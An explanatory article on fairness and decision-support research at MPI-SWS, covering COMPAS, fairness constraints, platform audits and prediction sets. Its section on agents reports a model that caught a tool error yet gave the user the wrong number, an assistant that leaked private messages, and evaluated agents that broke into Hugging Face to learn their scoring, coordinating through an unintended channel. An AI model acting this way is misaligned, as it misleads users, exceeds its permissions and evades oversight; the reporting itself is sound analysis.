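# Fair and human-centric machine learning at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

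## The institute, its researchers and the dispute over fair predictions

The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) is a computer science institute with sites in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern, in south-western Germany. The Max Planck Society, a publicly funded organisation with more than 80 institutes for basic research, founded it in 2004. Much of its research is on programming languages, distributed systems and proofs that a program does what its designers intended. It also studies computers' "interaction with the physical and social context" in which they operate, and three of its groups work mainly on that. Krishna Gummadi, in Saarbrücken, studies discrimination by algorithms. Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, in Kaiserslautern, designs systems that support human decisions. Adish Singla, also in Saarbrücken, works on machine teaching, which means choosing examples, tasks or feedback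 so that a learner reaches a known goal with as little teaching as possible.

### From networks to people

Gummadi came to the institute in July 2005 as a specialist in computer networks. His home page lists broadband access, peer-to-peer systems and trusted cloud computing as past interests. His current interest is "social computing", his term for systems such as Facebook, Yelp or Wikipedia, where people's behaviour affects the computation and vice versa. The move from networks to social computing was a short one. In 2007 he and four colleagues published one of the first large-scale measurements of several online social networks, which was network research with people as the nodes. This led to questions about who can see what a user posts, which news reaches whom and whose recommendations set the trends. In July 2015 he, Gomez Rodriguez and two younger colleagues presented their first workshop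 paper on fair classifiers. He became a director of the institute on 1 June 2019, and his group is still called Networked Systems.

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, has given all three group leaders five-year grants. *AI, Computing and Society*, the MPI-SWS news page for this area, summarizes each project. Gummadi's grant of 2.49 million euros, announced in September 2018, was for research on how to tell whether a computation that people depend on is fair, how to compare two such computations, and how to build a fair one from the start.

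Gomez Rodriguez won a grant of 1.49 million euros in September 2020. He argued in his proposal that machine learning had mostly aimed at programs that decide alone, whereas in practice human and algorithmic decisions influence each other, and people change their behaviour to get a better decision. He asked how to design algorithms that take this into account. His second grant, of about 2 million euros, followed in December 2024 and concerns counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had one thing been different and the rest stayed the same. In the proposal, he makes the bold promise of support systems that can only raise, and never lower, the average quality of human decisions.

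Singla worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing before his doctorate at ETH Zurich and joined the institute in October 2017. His grant of 1.5 million euros, announced in January 2022, funds research on how machines can help people learning to solve open-ended tasks such as programming, which have many solutions of varying quality and no fixed procedure for finding them.

### How a classifier takes over old bias

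Gummadi's question concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "repay" and "default". A classifier learns from a table in which each row is a past case. Most columns hold facts about the person, and one holds the label, which records how the case turned out or how somebody decided it. A simple classifier multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results into a score, and assigns a category according to whether the score is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights so that these categories match as many of the labels as possible.

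This procedure does not distinguish sound labels from prejudiced ones. If loan officers used to reject women who would have repaid, then judged against those past decisions, a classifier that rejects the same women makes fewer "errors" than one that accepts them.

Deleting the column for sex often fails as a remedy, because other columns carry much of the same information. Sex is the sensitive attribute here, a trait on which decisions should not wrongly depend. Suppose that 60 of every 100 women in the bank's files worked part-time, compared with 10 of every 100 men, and that the officers refused mostly women. Part-time work is then correlated with refusal in the files, regardless of how well it predicts repayment, so training gives it a negative weight. The classifier never receives an applicant's sex but still refuses women more often. It also refuses some part-time men whom the old officers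 would have accepted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make the same point more generally in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, where the scoring rules in their model have no access to a person's group but can still be biased between groups.

In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2017), Zafar and Valera, two members of the institute, and their co-authors Gummadi and Gomez Rodriguez drew on anti-discrimination law for two accounts of what makes such a classifier unfair, and added one of their own. Here x stands for the facts about a person, z for the sensitive attribute, y for the true value and ŷ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable value and −1 as the unfavourable one.

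- *Disparate treatment*: decisions change when only the sensitive attribute changes. A classifier avoids it if P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x).
- *Disparate impact*: different groups receive the favourable outcome at different rates. A classifier avoids it if P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1).
- *Disparate mistreatment*, the new notion: the classifier makes errors at different rates for different groups. For errors of every kind taken together, a classifier avoids it if P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1). One can impose the same equality on false positives alone, or on false negatives alone.

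Their illustration has six invented pedestrians, three men and three women, whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The two clues are a bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. One classifier stops anybody who shows either clue. It ignores gender, so there is no disparate treatment. But it stops all three men and only two of the women, which is disparate impact, and it catches both armed men but misses one of the two armed women, which is disparate mistreatment. Another classifier stops two men and two women and errs equally often on both sexes, but it does so by stopping a woman with a bulge in her clothing and not a man with the same bulge, which is disparate treatment.

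The choice of test depends on how far one trusts the past decisions in the data. Zafar and colleagues argue that comparing outcomes is safer in hiring or lending, where past decisions may be prejudiced and nobody can check them. Where later events show which decisions were right, they prefer to compare errors, since requiring equal outcomes could penalise people who were better qualified. Predicting crime seems to be such a case, and the argument became public over one tool used for it.

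### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium, and 8 to 10 as high.

An investigation by American journalists in May 2016 made the tool notorious. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth with later criminal records. The newsroom had two full years of follow-up for 7,214 people. It counted a medium or high score as a flag and found the following:

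| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those flagged, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not arrested again, share flagged (false alarms) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share not flagged (misses) | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged as likely reoffenders. The tool also failed to flag white reoffenders far more often than black ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

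Its maker, Northpointe, rejected this. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company accuses the journalists of choosing statistics that ignore the two groups' different rates of reoffending, and maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica conceded that one dataset contained overlapping time intervals, but these affected only four of 10,985 people and did not change the result. Another objection was that medium scores should not count as flags, but the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, with black defendants three times as likely as white ones to receive a false flag.

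The main disagreement was over what to measure, since neither side's central figures were wrong. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe measured how many of the people flagged by the tool reoffended.

### Why both could be right

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 reoffend and 10 do not, and 20 people in B, of whom 16 reoffend and 4 do not. A judge can interpret a flag the same way for defendants from either group, which is what Northpointe asked of a fair tool. But the tool wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in B, or 5%. ProPublica objected to this kind of gap, which here results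 only from the groups' different rates of reoffending.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one line:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. In the example, PPV and the miss rate are the same for both groups, so the difference comes only from p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B.

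Equalizing the false alarm rates makes the tool either miss more reoffenders in A or flag people less accurately in B. To lower A's rate to 5% while 80% of those flagged still reoffend, the tool can catch only 10 of the 50 reoffenders there instead of 40. To raise B's rate to 20% while still catching 16 reoffenders, it must also flag 16 people who would not reoffend, which lowers the share of flagged people in B who reoffend from 80% to 50%.

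The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap follows from the difference in base rates. If the tool had had its overall PPV of 61% and its overall miss rate of 37% in both groups, the base rates of 51% and 39% would alone have produced false alarm rates of about 42% and 26%. ProPublica measured 45% and 23%. By this estimate, about three quarters of the gap reflects the base rates, and the rest reflects the tool missing white reoffenders more often.

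Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result about three conditions on the scores, before anyone applies a threshold. The score should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people scored at 30% reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score, r, in both groups, and people who do not reoffend should have the same average score, h, in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of its reoffenders, so p × r + (1 − p) × h = p, where p is the group's base rate. This can be rearranged as h/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so if their base rates differ, all three conditions can hold only when h = 0 and r = 1, which is perfect prediction. Even a score that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so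 it applies to a human judge's estimates as well as to software.

Mathematics cannot settle the choice, so somebody has to make it. Zafar and colleagues, who cite both results, suggest starting from the harm. Before a trial, it may matter most that innocent people of every group run the same risk of detention, while in lending it may matter most that creditworthy people of every group run the same risk of refusal. Chouldechova shows how the choice can affect penalties in court. If every flag adds a fixed penalty, harmless members of the group with more false alarms receive a larger penalty, on average, than harmless members of the other group. The difference is the fixed penalty times the gap in false alarm rates. With ProPublica's figures, a rule that added one year for every flag would give harmless black defendants about eleven weeks more, on average, than harmless white ones. If a flag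 brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would mean that harmless black defendants received help more often.

Both sides of the dispute share a weakness, because nobody in Broward County measured reoffending itself. ProPublica counted new arrests, much as Northpointe had in its own 2009 study of the tool. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is too high relative to the 39%, and part of the "base rate" reflects discrimination. COMPAS would then be closer to the loan officers' files than to a case where events show who was right, and equal accuracy in predicting arrests would be a poor defence. ProPublica quotes researchers who raised the possibility of biased arrests in a study of a rival tool.

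Both theorems also cover only the prediction. In an American courtroom the score goes to a judge, who may follow it, discount it, or treat it differently from one defendant to the next, so the errors that put people in jail come from the judge and the tool together. Gomez Rodriguez's group in Kaiserslautern studied what happens when a person makes the final decision. Singla's group in Saarbrücken studied settings where the aim is for the person to learn and nobody is being judged. In those settings, an algorithm that always supplies the right answer may be a bad one if the pupil cannot solve the next task without it.

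## From fair classifiers to audits of platforms and AI agents, 2015 to 2026

### A limit on covariance

A loan classifier that never receives an applicant's sex can still refuse women more often, so a bank that wants equal outcomes has to change how the classifier is trained. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) showed one way to do this. They measured disparate impact by the American employment regulator's rule of thumb that the lower of two groups' acceptance rates should be at least 80% of the higher.

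This ratio is awkward to use in training, which improves a classifier through many small changes to its weights. A small change leaves the ratio as it was unless it happens to carry somebody across the threshold. Zafar and colleagues therefore replaced the ratio with a quantity that responds to every change. Each applicant lies at some distance from the boundary between acceptance and refusal, positive on the accepted side and negative on the refused side. Training minimises prediction error while keeping the covariance between this distance and the sensitive attribute below a limit c:

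minimise L(θ), subject to |(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss (a penalty for prediction errors), N for the number of people in the training data, zᵢ for person i's group (0 or 1), z̄ for the average of z, and d(xᵢ) for person i's distance from the boundary. The bank needs applicants' sex to compute the covariance during training, but the finished classifier doesn't use their sex, so it also avoids disparate treatment.

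The reverse version is based on a clause in American law that lets an employer justify some disparate impact by business necessity, as long as the impact is as small as possible. Training minimises the covariance subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*), where L(θ*) is the loss of the ordinary classifier and γ is the extra loss the employer will tolerate, as a fraction of L(θ*). A finer-grained variant sets a separate loss limit for each person, which can protect chosen people from losing a favourable decision.

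Zafar and colleagues tested the method on 45,222 census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000, and on 41,188 bank clients, predicting who would open a term deposit. Tightening the limit brought the groups' rates closer together, often with a small drop in accuracy. With the census data, the classifier put more women and fewer men in the high-income class. With the bank data, where the groups were clients aged 25 to 60 and everybody else, it moved younger and older clients out of the favourable class without moving anyone in. The person-by-person variant prevented such losses but was less accurate at the same ratio.

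The covariance can be zero even when the classifier accepts the two groups at different rates. It equals the product of the two groups' shares of the data times the difference between their average distances. Suppose the two members of one group have distances of 3 and −1, and the two members of the other both have distances of 1. The covariance is zero because both averages are 1, with the 3 offsetting the −1, but the classifier accepts half of the first group and all of the second.

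Equal acceptance rates also do not guarantee a covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do in a large enough sample. If the second group's distances are 1 and −1, the classifier accepts half of each group, but the covariance is −0.25, however many copies of these four people the data contain. Zafar and colleagues concede that they observed the link between covariance and acceptance ratio only in experiments. Anybody who uses the method should therefore check the acceptance rates directly afterwards.

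### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticised using the sensitive attribute in training but withholding it from decisions. They ran the group's code on invented hiring records in which employers had looked only at work experience. On average, the women had less experience and longer hair. The constrained classifier nearly equalised hiring rates for men and women by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

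If an employer has fixed how many people to hire from each group, the most accurate choice is to take the most promising candidates in each, which means using a separate threshold for each group. A classifier without access to group membership must infer it from other facts, and can at best match that accuracy. If those facts fully reveal the group, the classifier can do anything an openly sex-based one could, so Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat it as less suspect.

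They found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections to imitate past bias. Under the constraint, 43 applicants lost their admission, five of them women. They then compared the constraint with group thresholds on five public datasets. The percentages below are the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, so 100% means equal rates.

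| Prediction (protected group) | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Group thresholds, same accuracy as the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank customer subscribes (married people) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default (women) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves (married people) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves (married people) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

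The first row is hard to reconcile with the group's own census results, where the rates became nearly equal. Implementation may explain part of the discrepancy, since Lipton and colleagues describe the method as an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy. But their theorem doesn't depend on the implementation. The best remaining argument for the constraint is the practical one that an employer may not know an applicant's group when deciding, or the law may forbid using it.

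### Evening out the errors

In the 2017 paper on disparate mistreatment, Zafar and colleagues applied the same method to errors. They replaced the distance d with min(0, y × d), where y is the true value, 1 or −1. The result is zero for a correct prediction, because y and d have the same sign, and minus the person's distance from the decision boundary for a mistake. Only mistakes therefore contribute to the covariance, and a further factor can restrict it to false alarms or to misses.

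The researchers trained a classifier on ProPublica's records of 5,278 black and white defendants. Without a constraint, it was right 66.8% of the time. Its false alarm rate was 35% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants, while its miss rate was 31% for black defendants and 61% for white defendants. Constraining both kinds of error shrank the gap in false alarm rates from 18 percentage points to 3 and the gap in miss rates from 30 points to 11, while accuracy fell only to 66.1%. A method by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which sets a separate threshold for each group, reduced both gaps to about one point, with 64.5% accuracy.

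These figures make the constraint look slightly better than it is. The classifier used race as an input, so the test did not show that the method could also avoid disparate treatment. A cruder method, which penalised errors on the worse-treated group more heavily, left both gaps slightly smaller at nearly the same accuracy, though it did badly on some synthetic data. Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people. The constraint can also reduce accuracy much more than it did here. On a synthetic dataset where one group suffered more errors of both kinds, removing most of the disparity cut accuracy from 80% to 69%.

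Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to requiring equal false alarm rates across groups. As the COMPAS dispute showed, groups that reoffend at different rates can have different false alarm rates, even if a court detains everybody above the same level of risk. To equalise the rates, the court must release people in one group whom it considers dangerous, or detain people in the other whom it considers safe. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that such requirements can hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

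They also oppose ignoring the attribute. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. Lipton and colleagues would use the attribute to set different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel would normally use it only to estimate each person's risk, and then apply one threshold to everybody. This approach is attractive if the estimates are sound, but biased arrest records would distort them, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this problem is hard to fix. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, since those records may be less biased.

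### Groups that would not swap places

The group had by then begun to relax its own demand for equality. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, borrowed from economists' work on dividing goods, where a division is free of envy if nobody would rather have another person's share. They allow a separate classifier for each group under either of two conditions:

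- *Preferred treatment*: no group would receive more favourable decisions under another group's classifier. If B_z(θ) is the share of group z that classifier θ accepts, then B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for every other group z′.
- *Preferred impact*: every group receives at least as many favourable decisions as it would from a classifier that enforces equal acceptance rates.

In a test on 20,000 invented people, separate unconstrained classifiers for two groups were 87% accurate and accepted 16% of one group and 85% of the other. The second group's classifier would have accepted 20% of the first group. Requiring equal treatment and equal acceptance rates cut accuracy to 57%. Preferred treatment kept accuracy at 87%, while preferred impact reached 76% and accepted more people from both groups than strict equality did. On COMPAS data, census data and records of New York police stops, each preference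 condition alone reduced accuracy less than strict equality did. Imposing both together was slightly less accurate than strict equality on the census data.

This answers part of the criticism. A classifier built for women does not have to guess sex from hair length, and preferred impact lets a bank keep clients it would have to turn away under strict equality. But the preferred treatment classifier in the invented test still accepted 20% of one group and 84% of the other. If that gap came from prejudiced labels, the absence of envy would not correct it. Two people with the same risk can also receive different decisions because they belong to different groups, which is what Corbett-Davies and Goel want to avoid.

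Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a result a group prefers may be worse for some of its members, and leave this problem for later work. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) takes it up, arguing that group tests protect only the average member and can permit blatant unfairness to a person or a large subgroup. The paper allows departures from equality where they match individuals' preferences.

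### What the public thinks fair

Researchers had devised all these definitions, but in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans what they considered fair. They surveyed 196 experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the census. They told respondents that judges in Broward County used a program to help decide who gets bail. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire. They also rated each kind on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable, private, under the person's control or a cause of the outcome.

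Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. Support was lower for drug use (68%), personality (46%), the criminal records of family and friends (26%), and education and behaviour at school (21%). Majorities considered five of the ten kinds of information unfair to use, although none was race or sex. In a pilot survey, respondents most often gave relevance as a reason, citing it in 74% of answers. The two properties closest to discrimination did not significantly help predict the fairness judgments.

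A single simple classifier predicted from respondents' property ratings whether they would call an input fair with 88% accuracy, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about facts, especially about causes. If so, better evidence could settle some moral disputes. But respondents may have disliked an input first and rated it irrelevant afterwards. A pilot that asked only about the properties produced similar overall ratings, but that does not rule out that some individuals did this.

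The census-like panel ranked the inputs similarly, but its members agreed less with each other. It is also uncertain how far the results apply in other countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 such studies, found that 23 came from the United States alone and only one from Germany alone.

### Testing platforms from outside

Outside researchers cannot retrain Facebook's advertising system as they can a classifier built on public records, so they have to audit it through its inputs and outputs or through data that Facebook must release. Gummadi and colleagues, including Till Speicher, audited it in the 2018 paper *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*. Facebook had stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from selecting people by "ethnic affinity", but the paper showed that a malicious advertiser could still reach a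 highly skewed audience without using any sensitive attribute. Other data can act as a proxy for the banned attribute, just as it can when a sensitive column is deleted from a loan classifier's data. The paper argued that a test for discrimination should therefore examine who is in the audience.

Later audits in Gummadi's ERC project, *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*, covered data brokers, Russian-linked political adverts, and online marketplaces that recommend their own products, according to the project's public record on the EU's CORDIS website. More recent work concerns the right of access in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. MPI-SWS reports that Keerthana Karnam, Abhisek Dash and Sepehr Mousavi were runners-up for a French privacy prize in 2026 for research on how major platforms comply with this right.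 Researchers can use these copies to study what real users experienced, so incomplete copies weaken audits as well as users' right of access.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had followed a standard with roots in financial auditing, which relies on inspecting documents, interviewing staff and checking controls at one moment. These methods suit financial records better than feeds that change with each user's behaviour. The law does not define terms such as "plain and intelligible language", so platforms and auditors set their own benchmarks.

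Platforms' own explanations are poor evidence too. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok attached the reason "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They propose that auditors simulate users and record what the system does, for instance to check whether minors receive adverts based on profiling. But they note that small choices, such as how long a simulated session lasts, can change the conclusion. A fixed protocol would make audits comparable but could miss features specific to each platform.

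The EU's AI Act of 2024 raises a similar difficulty for classifiers. It treats software for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk and requires providers to examine their training data for possible bias, but it does not prescribe a single measure of bias. A provider could report equal acceptance rates, equal error rates or an absence of envy, and the COMPAS dispute shows that a tool can pass one fairness test and fail another.

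In the Max Planck Society's May 2026 interview *The foundations of AI systems are flaky*, Gummadi says he now concentrates on turning such policies into working procedures. MPI-SWS is a partner in SAIL, a project to build up an AI centre at the Portuguese institute INESC-ID with 13 million euros from the EU over six years. The plans, announced in April 2026, include an AI Ethics and Regulation Hub that will provide compliance guidelines and programmes for citizens and professionals.

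### Agents and their architecture

Much of the interview concerns AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that they can decide to use. Gummadi compares the model to a car engine, which does little until it is connected to fuel and a transmission. He thinks agency comes from the architecture around the model, meaning the rules that set what it may do, and grows as designers hand over more decisions. His group has found that GPT models call tools in a rapidly growing share of conversations.

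The group tested how models handle faulty tools by replacing a calculator's results with wrong ones. The models' reactions varied. In one case, a model caught the error with a rough estimate in its written reasoning but still gave the user the wrong number. When a weather tool reported 85 °C in Boston in February, a model changed the unit to Fahrenheit, but 85 °F (about 29 °C) is also implausible there at that time of year.

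Gummadi's students also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run on a user's own computer with access to files, email and messages. One student got it to reveal the contents of WhatsApp conversations with other people. In another trial, an assistant contacted a person, who then got it to write research reports at its owner's expense. These cases show that the weaknesses exist, but Gummadi gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how common they are.

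He is less worried about AI systems pursuing their own goals. He says an AI will not start acting in its own self-interest unless people design a "catastrophically bad system", though he adds that people sometimes seem to be heading that way. Two months later, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, after communicating through a channel that was not supposed to exist.

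Gummadi could read this as support for his view. Designers gave the agents hacking tools, a score to pursue and a faulty enclosure, and better engineering could have stopped them. The agents' apparent motive was the score, which people had set, and he doubts that anyone can yet measure a machine's intentions. Somebody more worried could reply that a leading company believed it had isolated these agents, and that they coordinated an attack nobody had ordered. Calling the design catastrophically bad afterwards would be little comfort, because its makers had not recognised the problem beforehand. The disagreement is about whether developers can identify such designs before running them.

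## Systems that help people decide, 2018 to 2026

### When to trust advice

A judge who sees a risk score must decide how much weight to give it. Most research on such tools assumed that people benefit from an algorithm's advice only if they know when to trust it, so researchers tried to help them decide, for instance by showing the algorithm's confidence or explaining its answers. Gomez Rodriguez's group looked for systems that would work even if people didn't know when to trust them. Their aim is complementarity, meaning that a person using the system does better than either the person or the system alone.

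In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes helped only partly. Because the advice was deliberately bad, the results show a worst case rather than everyday use.

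In the group's early work, published in 2020 and 2021, De, Okati and colleagues trained models that decide some cases alone and leave the others to a person. Such a model does not need to be accurate on the cases it hands over, but the person gets no help with them.

### A short list instead of an answer

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that helps the person with every case. The system shows a prediction set, which is a short list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The person must pick from that list.

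To build the lists, the designers need a classifier that gives every possible label a probability, and some test cases whose correct labels are known. For each test case they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. They also choose an error allowance α, the share of cases in which the list may omit the correct label. With m test cases, they sort the error scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.

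With nine test cases and an allowance of 20%, the cut-off is the eighth smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25. If the classifier gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the doctor has to choose between the first two.

The method works even with a poor classifier, which only makes the lists longer. Nine scores in order leave ten gaps, counting the ones at either end, and the score of a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eight of the gaps lie below the eighth score, so the list contains the right answer 80% of the time. This 80% is an average over many batches of test cases. The true figure for a single batch typically differs from it by about 12 percentage points if the batch has nine cases, and by about one if it has 1,200, the size in the paper's main simulations.

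A larger allowance makes the lists shorter, so the choice is easier but the right answer is missing more often. With m test cases there are only m possible cut-offs, so a computer can try them all and keep the one that should help people answer most accurately. The group predicts this accuracy from the mistakes people make without help. Suppose people who see a cat say "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and something else 10%. If the list contains only cat and dog, the group assumes that people keep the same two-to-one preference and are right 67% of the time. Real preferences can shift with the options listed, so the group also simulated people who violated this assumption, and most of them still benefited.

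In simulations with ten labels, a person and a classifier that were each right 70% of the time reached 87% together. A person with 90% accuracy became no more or less accurate when helped by a classifier with 30% accuracy. No real person had yet used the system, but the group predicted its accuracy from real data on the mistakes people make when labelling photographs. The predicted accuracy with lists was about 99%, compared with 95% for people alone and 93% to 96% for three classifiers.

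### A test with real people

For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online and collected 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories. Some questionnaires accepted only answers from the list, while others added an "Other" option that let people pick any category.

Online workers labelling photographs were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. At every competitive error allowance, the workers did better when they had to choose from the system's list than when they could also choose "Other". The "Other" option brings back the problem of judging when to distrust the system. But a specialist who is better than the classifier might gain more from overruling it.

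The study's method also learns from people's actual choices instead of relying on the assumed preferences. Trying every cut-off separately would take too many answers, so the method infers what each person would have done with other lists. If somebody picks the right answer from a list of five, it assumes they would also have picked it from any shorter version that still contained it. If they miss a right answer that was on the list, it assumes they would have missed it on a longer list too. The method tests the middle cut-off first, and each answer settles about half of the remaining cut-offs. With 120 cut-offs, a full round takes about 7 answers instead of 120.

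### Fighting a wildfire

Many decisions come in sequences, where each one changes the options for the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the short list to such tasks. Their system uses a deep Q-network, a program that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. The paper calls it an AI agent, though it is not a language model with tools. The system rescales the network's scores to run from 0 to 1 and offers the person an action set, which contains the best action and every other action a for which

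q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε

Here q is the rescaled score, W is a small random boost, and ε sets how much choice the person keeps. Suppose four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. Without the boost, ε = 0.1 allows the first two actions and ε = 0.5 allows the first three. At ε = 1 the person may take any action, and at ε = 0 they can almost always take only the network's highest-scoring action.

The boost makes the search for the best ε easier because the average result then changes smoothly with ε, so a bad result at one value is also evidence against nearby values. Without the boost, a tiny change in ε could add an action and change the results abruptly. The search divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the midpoint of each in several games. It drops any interval whose midpoint does much worse than the best midpoint, splits the remaining intervals in half, and repeats with more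 games per midpoint.

The group tested the system with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, while the others may spread the fire to neighbouring tiles. Each tile that catches fire lowers the reward by one, or slightly less if it catches fire later. At the best ε, people with the system did 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the network alone.

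Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from following a network that was already much better than they were. The evidence for complementarity is the 2.31%, which is statistically significant but may be overstated because it comes from the best of dozens of settings. It also comes from a single toy game.

### Answers the list leaves out

A prediction set can exclude the correct answer that a person would have chosen without help. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm: somebody who succeeded alone would have failed with the system. In his latest grant proposal, Gomez Rodriguez promises systems that never lower the average quality of decisions, but such systems could still cause this harm in individual cases, for example by leading a doctor to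 misdiagnose a patient.

The group's method lets the designer cap the harm before anyone uses the system. It takes cases that people have decided without help and counts how often a person was right but the list would have omitted the right answer. With 99 cases and a cap of 5%, it accepts a cut-off only if this happens in at most four of them, because the next case might also go wrong, which would make five in 100.

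The count equals the harm only if anybody who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter one, as the human study assumed. Nobody can test this, because a person can see a case for the first time only once. A weaker assumption is that shorter lists make people more accurate on average. The photograph study supported this except for very easy images, but the weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm. The range runs from the original count to that count plus all the cases in which a person was wrong on their own and the list contained the right answer. Because people on their own were wrong about 24% of the photographs, the limits could be up to 24 percentage points apart, which is too far for a useful guarantee in medicine.

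In tests on the photographs, every setting that removed labels caused some harm, and capping harm at 1% ruled out the most accurate settings. The method treats all mistakes as equally bad, and because its cap applies to average harm, one group of patients could be harmed at a much higher rate.

Forced choice also takes away some of a person's agency but leaves them responsible for the result. In the 2022 paper, the group compares it to aircraft controls that stop pilots from taking certain actions, and accepts that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. The design was meant to spare experts from having to judge when to distrust the system, but they need that judgment to use an off switch well.

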